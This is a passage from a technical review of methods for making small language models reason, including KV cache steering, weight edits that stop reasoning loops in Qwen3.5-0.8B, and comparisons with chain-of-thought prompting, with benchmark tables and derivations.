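In one illustration, both prompts contain an answered question about the capital of France, then ask what happens if you drop a glass. The positive prompt includes a sentence of explanation before "The answer is Paris", and the negative prompt gives only the answer. The last token has attended to all the examples, so its cache entry may reflect whether they contained reasoning steps. The final settings used 100 to 400 pairs of prompts, with 5 to 12 examples in each prompt.

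Step 5 needs an adjustment because a model predicts the first word of its reply while it processes the last token of the prompt. Changing that token's cache entry afterwards would be too late to affect the first word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt and change the entry of the token before it. The model then uses the changed entry when it processes the line break and predicts the first word. The extra token could slightly alter a reply by itself, so a fair comparison needs it in the unsteered prompt too.

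### How far a changed value moves the model

In practice, the method almost always changes only the values. A search for good settings, run separately for each model and benchmark, set $c^k$ to zero in 23 of 24 cases.

Pustovit (2026) offers a likely reason in *Knowledge Packs*. Llama and Qwen models mark a token's position by rotating its key but not its value. The difference between keys from two positions therefore mixes content with position. When Pustovit changed both keys and values at a strength of 1, only 27% of the model's code was syntactically valid. The same problem could affect the pairs in step 2, because the prompts with reasoning steps are longer, so their last tokens come at later positions.

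The effect of a changed value is easy to work out for a single layer. If a later token gives the changed entry an attention weight of $a$, and the keys stay the same, its attention output $o$ becomes

$$o^* = o + a\,c^v S^v.$$

With an attention weight of 0.05 on the changed entry and a strength of 6, the output moves by $0.3\,S^v$. The chosen strengths, which ranged from 1 to 10, are therefore less extreme than they look. The output hardly moves for tokens with little attention weight on that entry.

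A single cache entry has to reproduce the effect of several worked examples, which may not be possible. Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that changing one existing token can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on an attention head. Their proof holds the rest of the context fixed and adjusts both the key and the value. In their measurements, the match became less accurate as the imitated prompt grew longer. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add whole sets of keys and values computed from text to selected layers. On tests of steering a model's personality, this worked about as well as prompting and better than activation steering.

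### Results on six small models

Belitsky and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models: SmolLM2-360M, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini (3.8B) and Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmarks were GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC), CommonsenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and PIQA (two-option questions about everyday physical tasks). The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step", and activation steering added a difference-of-means vector at every new token. The table shows some of the results with greedy decoding, as percentages of correct answers.

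| Benchmark | Model | No steering | Prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering | Cache steering and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.2-3B | 74.3 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-4-mini | 84.6 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2-0.5B | 17.4 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 18.0 | 25.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 68.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 72.1 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4-mini | 77.9 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 75.7 |
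| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2-0.5B | 47.4 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 45.4 |
| PIQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| PIQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |

Cache steering improved on the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but by an average of only 1.3 points. The prompt gained 1.4 points on average. Cache steering beat the prompt in 13 combinations and beat activation steering in 19. It did best on ARC-Challenge, where it improved all six models and beat the prompt on each.

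Some of these comparisons are poor tests of whether reasoning helps, because the model cannot answer the questions. Without steering, SmolLM2-360M scored 24.3% on ARC-Challenge, 19.7% on CommonsenseQA and 50.4% on PIQA, which is about what guessing would produce.

The gains were also smaller when the models sampled their replies. Averaged over five runs, cache steering beat no steering in 14 of the 24 combinations, by 0.6 points on average. On GSM8K, five of the six models did slightly worse with steering. As in Zhang and Viteri's experiment, the researchers tuned the steering for each model and benchmark but tried only one wording of the prompt.

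### Longer replies

The next table shows results averaged over the six models, still with greedy decoding. Gains are in percentage points over no steering, and lengths are in tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain: prompt | Gain: cache steering | Gain: both | Length: no steering | Length: prompt | Length: cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 121 | 190 | 304 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 65 | 146 | 299 |
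| PIQA | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 119 | 201 | 364 |
| GSM8K | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 174 | 191 | 181 |

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, cache steering made replies two to five times as long, and much longer than those the prompt produced. The most extreme case was SmolLM2-360M, whose replies on CommonsenseQA grew from 19 tokens to 295. The extra text brought only small gains in accuracy.

On GSM8K, neither length nor accuracy changed much. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the models already write out steps for these problems because they saw the dataset in training. The steering was also weaker on GSM8K, with chosen strengths of 1 to 3 compared with 4 to 10 elsewhere.

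The most useful change may be in the order of the reply rather than its length. In the published examples from Llama-3.2-1B, the unsteered model answers first and then justifies its answer, while the steered model discusses the options before answering. On a question about how a college should use the "universal systems model" to deal with a parking shortage, the unsteered model picks a wrong option and defends it, but the steered model goes through gathering data, consulting the community, building and checking again, and reaches the right option. Wei and colleagues found that reasoning after the answer did not help, so this change of order could matter even when the reply gets no longer.

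Reasoning first can also lead a model away from a correct answer. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B correctly answers that the windshield wiper helped people by making driving in bad weather safer. With steering, it reasons that wipers saved drivers from stopping and starting, then chooses the option about driving too fast.

These examples and the reply lengths are good evidence that cache steering can make a model reason, but they don't show how often it corrects collapsed reasoning. Measuring that would require counting the replies that contain steps before the answer.

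### Adding a prompt, and a larger model

Anyone who already uses a chain-of-thought prompt can expect a small gain at best from adding cache steering. The combination beat the prompt alone in 18 of the 24 cases, and the average gain across all 24 was 0.6 points. It beat both single methods in 12 cases. The combination can also be worse than steering alone. On GSM8K, the prompt alone lowered Phi-4-mini's score, and adding it to cache steering lowered the score from 78.5% to 75.7%.

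Belitsky and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B, again reporting percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | No steering | Prompt | Cache steering | Cache steering and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 93.0 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| GPQA | 40.4 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| MATH (part of the test set) | 66.2 | 62.7 | 73.6 | 65.0 |

The 7.4-point gain on MATH is the largest in the study, and it disappeared when the researchers added the prompt. On GPQA, steering and the prompt each raised the number of correct answers by nine, out of 198 questions. Belitsky and colleagues think these results suggest that the method may work better in larger models. But they didn't test the small models on GPQA or MATH. On ARC-Challenge, the only benchmark used for all the models, the 70-billion-parameter model gained less than any of the small ones, though at 93% it had little room to improve.

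### Whether repeated additions build up

The main argument for changing the cache is stability. When a researcher adds a vector to a hidden state, the effect passes through all later layers and enters the cache, where it influences later tokens. If the researcher adds the vector again at every token, each addition combines with the effects of earlier ones, and these could build up until the text deteriorates. A cached entry is fixed, and no later layer processes it again, so Belitsky and colleagues conclude that they can change entries in every layer without the changes compounding. The first version of their paper, *KV Cache Steering for Inducing Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025), adds that the method leaves the queries unchanged, which may help the model keep track of the question.

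Cache steering avoids a new intervention at every token, but its effects can still accumulate. The stored entry stays fixed, while the tokens that read it change. The first new token picks up a changed value in layer 1 and carries the effect into layer 2 in its hidden state. This alters its query, key and value in layer 2, where it also picks up another changed value from the cache. Its own altered keys and values are then added to the cache.

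To test stability, Belitsky and colleagues varied the settings for Llama-3.2-1B on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. As $c^v$ rose from 1 to 10, accuracy peaked at 55.0% at a strength of 6 and fell below 52% above 8, compared with 53.7% without steering. Changing $c^k$ between 0 and 0.4 also had little effect, and accuracy was highest at 0.3, at 56.4%. Accuracy never collapsed, so the method seems fairly stable over this range. However, a score near 55% on this many questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these results don't establish which setting is best.

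Cache steering and activation steering differ both in what they change and in how often they change it, so the comparison between them does not isolate the benefit of using the cache. Isolating it would require comparing cache steering with a single addition to the hidden state, such as the one Zhang and Viteri made.

Results from other studies suggest that steering once is often enough, whichever representation it changes. Zhu and Zhu steered only the hidden state of the last prompt token, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to general accuracy. It even influenced how the models formatted their final answers after reasoning. Their tasks were safety, sentiment, politeness and answer format, so it is uncertain whether these results extend to making a model start reasoning.

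Repetition is not always harmful, either. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the highest strengths used with a difference-of-means vector, set by the point where the text began to break down:

| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

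The limit for steering all output tokens equals the limit for steering one prompt token, which suggests that additions during the reply don't compound strongly. Steering the whole prompt was much more disruptive. Spacing out the additions may also reduce disruption. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) repeatedly added a vector with the same norm as the hidden state at paragraph breaks in Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning traces, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.8 points.

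Changes to the cache can also be too strong. When Pustovit changed only the cached values to make models write more careful code, all of Qwen3-8B's programs were syntactically valid at a strength of 2, but only 20% were at a strength of 3. Llama-3.1-8B broke down between strengths of 5 and 7. These tests changed the entries for a whole cached text, a larger intervention than changing those for a single token. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) multiply the cached keys of an instruction to increase the model's attention to it. To avoid steering too strongly, their method weakens the change at any step where the unsteered model gives too low a probability to the steered model's top choice of word.

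### Time per token

Cache steering takes almost no extra time once the vectors exist. On an H100 graphics processor with one question at a time, Belitsky and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per token with or without cache steering. Activation steering took about 15, and the gap was wider when the model processed 16 questions together. Adding a vector takes very little computation compared with running the rest of the model, so most of the slowdown probably comes from the software that interrupts the model at every token. Adding a vector to the hidden state only once should largely avoid this slowdown.

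The length of the reply matters more to a user. At 10 milliseconds per token, the average ARC-Challenge reply would take 1.2 seconds without steering and 3.0 seconds with cache steering.

### Choosing a style of reasoning

The examples in the paired prompts can also influence the style of the model's reasoning. Belitsky and colleagues took 20 questions from ARC-Challenge, prepared reasoning traces for each question in five styles, and computed a separate set of vectors for each style. They then steered SmolLM2-360M on 20 test questions and checked whether the replies had the intended form.

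| Style | Form | Replies in that form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | Step 1, Step 2 and so on | 95 |
| Causal chain | If one thing, then another, therefore a third | 95 |
| Analogy | A comparison with something similar | 90 |
| Strategy and execution | "Strategy:" and then "Solution:" | 35 |
| Annotated deduction | A premise in brackets, an arrow and an inference | 15 |

With only 20 questions, the best style's 95% is 19 replies and the worst style's 15% is three. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 76% to 99% for the best style and from 5% to 36% for the worst, so the difference between them is real, but the exact rates are very uncertain.

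The strategy and annotated styles were the weakest. Every reply in the strategy style began with "Strategy:", but half of them repeated the word in a loop, probably because the researchers had not adjusted the steering strength for each style. Most replies in the annotated style opened with a word or phrase in brackets but did not continue with a deduction. The researchers suspect that the model had rarely seen this format in training.

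The test measured the form of the reasoning, not its quality. For example, when asked what happens when a planet starts to spin faster, the model steered towards analogy wrote that, "just like Earth", planets with higher rotation rates tend to have more massive cores. All the replies steered towards analogy began with "Just like", so part of the effect may come from the opening words, as with Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vectors. Comparing the cache change with a prefill such as "Step 1:" would be a simple way to test how much the cache change adds.

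## Controlling how long the model reasons and making it stop

Getting a small model to start reasoning is of little use if it never stops. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which Qwen describes as prone to loops, is an extreme case. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) ran it twice in reasoning mode on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The model closed its reasoning trace on one problem in one run and two in the other, yet its accuracy averaged 15.4%, or 77 problems. Nearly all the correct answers must have come from unfinished traces, and counting only finished replies would have put the score below 1%.

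In a typical loop, the model repeats a phrase such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it runs out of tokens. Raising the token limit hardly helps. *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) raised it from 32,768 to 81,920, and only one of 454 unfinished replies reached its end. Using a larger model helps much more. The 0.8B model ran out of tokens on all four attempts at 426 of the 500 problems, compared with 97 for Qwen3.5-2B.

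### Editing the weights to end the loops

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by directly changing its parameters (weights). Astra could not use gradients, the usual basis of training, but it could run the small model on 50 batches of text. The report appeared on 2 November, and the other studies of these loops followed within the month.

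Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes how Astra went about it:

1. Write four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. Compute the difference-of-means vector that points from the productive texts to the looping ones, and scale it to length 1. This is the loop direction.
3. In layers 15 and 19, take the matrix that produces the output of the feed-forward part. Find the 64 columns that contribute most to the loop direction on looping text.
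4. Subtract six times each column's component along the loop direction, so that a column that used to add an amount $a$ along it now adds $-5a$.

This changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the share of replies that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. The score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, tripled. (The starting score is lower than Syed's 15.4%, probably because the sampling settings differed.)

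Astra found the final settings by trial and error on training problems from GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes:

| Change in layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| All columns, component removed | 33 |
| All columns, twice the component subtracted | 43 |
| All columns, three times the component subtracted | 48 |
| 64 columns per layer, six times the component subtracted | 55 |
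| A random direction | 12.5 |

The random direction had little effect, so the result depends on which direction is used, not just on disturbing the model. Astra produced no meaningful gain in Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops.

### Why this edit is activation steering

Suppose a matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into the output $Wx$. Add to it the matrix $vu^{\top}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_iu_j$. Then

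$$(W+vu^{\top})\,x = Wx + v\,(u^{\top}x) = Wx + (u\cdot x)\,v.$$

The edit adds the vector $v$, multiplied by $u\cdot x$, to the layer's output. Since the layer adds this output to the hidden state, the edit is equivalent to activation steering with vector $v$ and strength $u\cdot x$. The strength depends on the input, so it can differ from token to token.

In Astra's edit, $v$ is the loop direction. If $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W$, then $u_j=-6\,(v\cdot w_j)$ for the 64 chosen columns and zero for the rest. For example, suppose $v=(1,0)$, the columns of $W$ are $(2,1)$ and $(0,3)$, and we edit only the first. Then $u=(-12,0)$. For the input $(1,1)$, the original output is $(2,4)$, and the edit adds $-12\,(1,0)$, giving $(-10,4)$. The component along the loop direction changes from 2 to −10, and the other component stays the same. The edit doesn't change the output for the input $(0,1)$.

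On 17 November, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argued in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that Astra had in effect combined known steering methods with well-chosen synthetic data. They improved the edit by keeping $v$ and training $u$. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than the model's own replies did.

Barry had already replaced most of Astra's search with a standard optimisation method. Finding $v$ took Astra 15 minutes, but choosing the columns and strengths took about eight hours. Barry instead labelled tokens from the model's own traces as looping or productive, and looked for the smallest $u$ that pushes on the former and leaves the latter nearly alone:

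$$\min_u \sum_j |u_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad u\cdot x_t \le -\delta \ \text{(looping)}, \qquad |u\cdot x_t|\le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive)}.$$

No $u$ satisfies every condition, so the method penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Computing each solution took about a minute. With Astra's direction, the resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's own edit in the same test, and changed an eighth as many weights. With a direction computed from the model's own traces, the edit scored 47.8%.

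The equation above is exact for any edit of this form. For fine-tuning in general, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive a first-order equivalence in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, which holds approximately when the changes are small. A steering vector is easier to adjust or remove, but edited weights run in ordinary software without any intervention at each token.

### Small edits that act as fixed vectors

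Syed used ordinary gradient training to end the loops. The unedited model solved problems from the MATH training set with its reasoning mode off. Syed kept 7,111 correct solutions, placed each inside a reasoning trace with a closing tag and a final answer, and trained the model on them. Syed allowed only the weights with the largest gradients to change. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500 in reasoning mode, again with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

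| Weights changed | How Syed chose them | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 15.4 |
| 140 | Largest gradients | 39.0 |
| 1,398 | Largest gradients | 42.9 |
| 1,398 | At random | 16.3 |
| 139,750 | Largest gradients | 45.5 |
| 139,750 | At random | 43.4 |

The choice of weights mattered for the smaller edit but hardly at all for the largest, which is about the size of Astra's. Fifty training examples were enough to reach 39.6% with 1,398 weights.

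Almost two thirds of those 1,398 weights lay in just four columns, spread over the first three layers. The inputs to these columns are unusually steady. One of them averaged −2.69 with a standard deviation of only 0.07. If training changes column $c$ by $\Delta_c$, the output changes by $x_c\Delta_c$, and when $x_c$ always stays close to its average $\mu_c$, this is nearly the same vector at every token:

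$$x_c\,\Delta_c \approx \mu_c\,\Delta_c.$$

In many models, training could produce such a constant push through a bias, a fixed list of numbers that a layer adds to its output. Qwen3.5-0.8B's linear layers have no biases, so the push apparently comes from the steady inputs instead.

To check this, Syed trained only the four columns, computed the constant vector for each of the three layers, and added them to the unedited model. On the first 96 problems of MATH-500, the model scored 45.8% with the three vectors, 42.7% with the four-column edit and 11.5% with neither. The vectors matched the edit's accuracy but closed fewer traces, 57 compared with 69. Syed did not run this test on the larger edits, so parts of those edits may work differently.

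The edit did more than make the closing tag more likely everywhere. Syed gave the unedited model traces that the edited model had finished, and in 94% of them it assigned the closing tag a probability above 0.5 at the right place. The unedited model can therefore stop once a solution is complete, but it rarely completes one in its own traces.

Ending the loops did not make reasoning mode much better than leaving it off. With the mode off, the unedited model scored 41.0%, close to the edited models' scores in reasoning mode, possibly because the training taught the model to put the same kind of solution inside a trace. On GSM8K, the largest edit raised accuracy in reasoning mode from 13.6% to 56.1%, compared with 55.5% for the unedited model with the mode off. The same edit brought no improvement on the HumanEval programming problems.

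### Combining the two edits

Syed also compared both kinds of edit under Takehi and colleagues' conditions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, where a reply counted as correct only if the model had closed the trace and finished. "Half strength" means that Syed halved the changes to the weights.

| Edit | Correct (%) | Hit the limit (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1 | 32.0 | 21,966 |
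| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 45.7 | 11.5 | 6,861 |
| Syed's, 139,750 weights | 45.6 | 16.2 | 7,501 |
| Syed's, 139,750 weights at half strength | 46.7 | 42.9 | 16,230 |
| Astra's and Syed's 139,750 weights | 49.7 | 0.5 | 4,382 |
| Astra's and Syed's 139,750 weights at half strength | 62.2 | 8.2 | 11,523 |

The score is the share of replies that finished multiplied by the accuracy of those replies. For Astra's edit, Syed's 1,398-weight edit and the best combination, this gives

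$$0.678\times 76.8\% \approx 52.1\%, \qquad 0.876\times 52.2\% \approx 45.7\%, \qquad 0.918\times 67.8\% \approx 62.2\%.$$

With Astra's edit, the model left many replies unfinished but was usually right when it did finish. Syed's edit made it finish far more often, but its answers were less accurate. Combining the two edits kept much of the accuracy and got the model to finish most of the replies it had left unfinished.

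The ranking depends on the token limit. At 4,096 tokens, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. Syed's was still ahead at 16,384 tokens, so it or a combination would be a better choice when replies can't be very long. The 62.2% is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from three strengths Syed tried on MATH-500 itself. But a quarter of the full strength also reached 59.8%, so the gain does not depend on a single lucky setting.

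### Plain remedies for the same loops

A user can also try to stop the loops without touching the model's internals. Yang and colleagues tested several such remedies on Qwen3.5-0.8B, choosing the settings on separate practice problems:

- **A prompt** that asks the model to stop repeating itself.
- **A higher temperature**, 1.0 instead of 0.6.
- **A repetition penalty**, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared.
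- **A forced ending**, which closes the trace after 8,192 tokens and gives the model up to 4,096 more for its answer.
- **A loop detector**, which forces the ending as soon as it finds, for example, the same block of up to 200 words three times in a row.
- **A closing-tag bonus**, which raises the score of the tag that ends the trace.
- **Turning reasoning mode off.**

| Remedy | MATH-500: correct (%) | MATH-500: finished (%) | MATH-500: average tokens | GSM8K: correct (%) |
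|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 7.1 | 30,900 | 13.7 |
| Prompt | 7.9 | 7.1 | 30,800 | 13.6 |
| Higher temperature | 17.6 | 18.0 | 29,600 | 33.2 |
| Repetition penalty | 22.8 | 25.0 | 27,000 | 43.1 |
| Forced ending | 33.4 | 34.2 | 10,900 | 53.7 |
| Loop detector | 33.6 | 34.1 | 10,900 | 53.0 |
| Closing-tag bonus | 39.6 | 47.5 | 18,800 | 58.2 |
| Reasoning mode off | 48.6 | 85.9 | 8,300 | 58.1 |
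| Astra's edit | 51.7 | 69.1 | 21,900 | 67.6 |

The prompt had no useful effect. The unaltered model looped even with the presence penalty of 1.5 that Qwen recommends for text tasks in reasoning mode. The penalty doesn't grow when a token appears again, which may be why it does so little against a loop whose words have all appeared before.

A token limit saves computation but doesn't produce an answer, so the model needs room to write one after its reasoning is forced to end. Even this often fails. Across three sets of mathematics problems, 46% to 70% of the forced answers used up their 4,096 tokens, and most of those were still repeating themselves when they ran out.

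Turning reasoning mode off recovered 93% of the gain from Astra's edit on MATH-500 and used less than half as many tokens. With the saved tokens, a user can generate several replies and take the most common answer. With reasoning off, a vote over four replies, each limited to 8,192 tokens, scored 56.1% on MATH-500 and beat a single reply from the edited model. On GSM8K, the vote matched the edited model's single reply. The edit kept a clear lead only on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, where it beat the same kind of vote by 5.5 points.

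Yang and colleagues' results mostly indicate that Astra's edit helps the model finish, although Syed suggests that it improves how the model reasons. On the MATH-500 problems where the unedited model always ran out of tokens, 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers were to problems that the unedited model had solved at least once in 32 attempts with simple remedies. The edit still helps someone who wants a single reply, because one success in 32 attempts is far from reliable. But when both versions finished, the edited model was no more accurate than the unedited one with a forced ending, a loop detector or a higher temperature.

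Getting the model to finish more replies also raises accuracy less when many of its finished answers are wrong. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, only 48.7% of the unedited model's finished answers were correct. Astra's edit raised overall accuracy by 3.5 points, and a higher temperature raised it by 2.0.

Syed's combined edit may do better than these remedies. It scored 62.2%, compared with 56.1% for the vote, and its replies averaged 11,523 tokens, compared with about 15,000 for the four replies in the vote. But the two results come from separate experiments, and the edit's strength was the best of three tried on the test problems.

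Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the original experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Claude raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how often it could run the small model. It did so by changing the last stage of the model, where the hidden state becomes a score $z_i$ for each token. Part of the edit multiplied all the scores by a constant $s$. At temperature $T$, the probability of a token is proportional to

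$$e^{s z_i/T} = e^{z_i/(T/s)},$$

so this is the same as changing the temperature to $T/s$. A constant of 0.6, for instance, would turn a temperature of 0.6 into 1.0. This part alone brought the score to about 21%, or roughly a third of the gain, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement on IFEval. The rest of the edit changed the scores of "Wait" and the closing tag. A user might therefore get a similar result by combining a higher temperature with adjusted scores for those two tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues report these settings one at a time.

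### Length set before the trace begins

Models that can finish may still reason for longer than a problem requires. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a linear probe can predict the length of a reasoning trace from the hidden state at the tag that opens it. They studied Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On MATH problems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual number of reasoning tokens.

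The probe may simply detect how hard a problem is, since harder problems usually lead to longer traces. Sheng and colleagues therefore tested whether they could change the length by steering. MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. For each level $i$ from 2 to 5, they subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest level:

$$r_i = \mu_i - \mu_1.$$

The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of about 0.99), and their length increased with difficulty. The researchers averaged them into one steering vector and added it at strengths from −0.2 to 0.2.

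Increasingly negative strengths shortened the traces without changing the length of the final answer, but they also generally lowered accuracy. Small positive strengths slightly improved accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 82.8% to 83.0% on MATH-500 and from 28.3% to 29.6% on the 2024 AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more on the AIME, from 50.4% to 55.0%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is between one and two extra problems on average.

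The vector also changes the score of the closing tag, which helps explain how it controls length. These experiments used models that normally finish, so they don't show whether the vector would also stop loops. In a looping model, making the closing tag somewhat more likely may end the trace before the model has found a solution.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, steer the model towards progress rather than a particular reasoning length. At points where the model is unsure how to begin its next step, they sample 32 possible steps and have a language model judge which ones advance the solution. They compute a set of steering vectors from the differences between the hidden states of useful and useless steps, then apply a suitable one at similar points in new problems. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy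 rose from 89.4% to 90.2% on MATH-500 and from 33.3% to 40.8% on the 2025 AIME, though the AIME gain amounts to only nine more correct replies out of 120.

### Fewer, fuller steps

*DenseSteer*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, aims at the layout of the reasoning. Ouyang, Lin and Kim (2026), in *DenseSteer*, noticed that the stronger Qwen2.5 models often solve GSM8K problems in fewer steps, with more text in each. They define reasoning density as the number of tokens divided by the number of steps, where a blank line marks the start of a new step. The method works as follows:

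1. Have the small model solve 50 GSM8K problems.
2. Have GPT-5.1 rewrite each solution in fewer, fuller steps without changing its content.
3. From the hidden states at the last token of both versions, compute the difference-of-means vector that points from the originals to the rewrites.
4. Add this vector at every token of a new reply.

Rewriting the small model's own solutions keeps the text close to what the model would normally produce. The small model assigned lower probability to text from a larger model, especially one from another family.

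The researchers used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The table shows percent accuracy for the two 3-billion-parameter models. AMC and OlympiadBench are also sets of competition problems, and the average weights each benchmark by its number of questions.

| Model | Method | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
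|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard prompt | 61.2 | 83.6 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompt for dense steps | 19.8 | 20.0 | 32.8 | 9.8 | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DenseSteer | 62.5 | 84.8 | 64.6 | 20.7 | 42.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Standard prompt | 52.5 | 79.0 | 46.0 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompt for dense steps | 21.7 | 31.3 | 19.6 | 5.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
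| Llama-3.2-3B | DenseSteer | 52.7 | 79.7 | 43.4 | 10.5 | 25.0 | 6.7 |

DenseSteer raised Qwen's average by 1.3 points and Llama's by 0.2. Llama lost 2.6 points on MATH-500, and its 10-point gain on AMC amounts to only four problems. A steering vector computed from a larger Llama's solutions did better, averaging 53.5%, and the best of the fine-tuned Llama models averaged 54.2%.

The density measure is also easy to raise without improving the reasoning. A 200-token solution in ten steps has a density of 20, and deleting every second blank line raises it to about 40 without changing a word. The steering vector may therefore partly encode layout.

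The prompt for dense steps did so badly that its result is probably weak evidence about requests for brevity. It was adapted from the instruction given to GPT-5.1 for rewriting solutions, which a 3-billion-parameter model may have handled poorly. A short request to keep the steps brief would be a fairer comparison. Google's 20% reduction in Gemma 4's traces suggests that such requests can shorten reasoning in a model that follows them. For a model that is already looping, however, Yang and colleagues' failed prompt is the closer precedent.

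## Choosing between a prompt and internal steering

To get a small model to show its reasoning, one should usually try a chain-of-thought prompt first. Internal steering is worth the extra effort only if it achieves something the prompt can't. Whether it does depends on the task, the model family and the starting point of the comparison. The effect of model size is much less clear.

### Steering minus prompting at different sizes

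The first table gives each model's accuracy with steering alone minus its accuracy with a chain-of-thought prompt, in percentage points, so positive numbers favour steering. It covers the features that He and colleagues raised at the first token of the reply. The logical-deduction task, from BIG-Bench Hard, involves working out the order of three objects.

| Model | Features raised | GSM8K | Logical deduction |
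|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | +0.9 | −16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | −1.1 | −10.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | −4.1 | +15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −6.0 | −15.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | −21.8 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | −7.3 | −6.4 |

The effect of model size on how steering compares with the prompt differs between the two tasks. On GSM8K, steering does worse relative to the prompt in the larger model of each family. On logical deduction, steering comes closer to the prompt in the larger Qwen and Llama models than in the smaller ones. Steering beats the prompt by 15.6 points in Gemma-3-4B on logical deduction, mostly because the prompt lowered accuracy from 59.6% with direct answers to 50.0%.

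The rows also differ in more than model size. He and colleagues used a different number of features in each family, and the autoencoders came from three sources. A length limit may have lowered the Qwen3 models' prompted scores on GSM8K.

The second table gives the same difference for cache steering, in which Belitsky and colleagues changed one entry of the key-value cache before the model replied.

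| Model | Parameters | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | +0.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | +3.2 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | +2.1 | −4.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | +1.3 | +3.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | +0.6 | not tested |

Cache steering beat the prompt on ARC-Challenge in all seven models. That consistency is better evidence than any single difference, since a gap of about a point on 1,172 questions could easily be chance. The small advantage may still come from tuning, which only the steering received. On GSM8K, steering trailed the prompt in four of six models. The difference between the two methods shows no steady trend with model size on either benchmark, even among the Llama models.

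### The same model from two starting points

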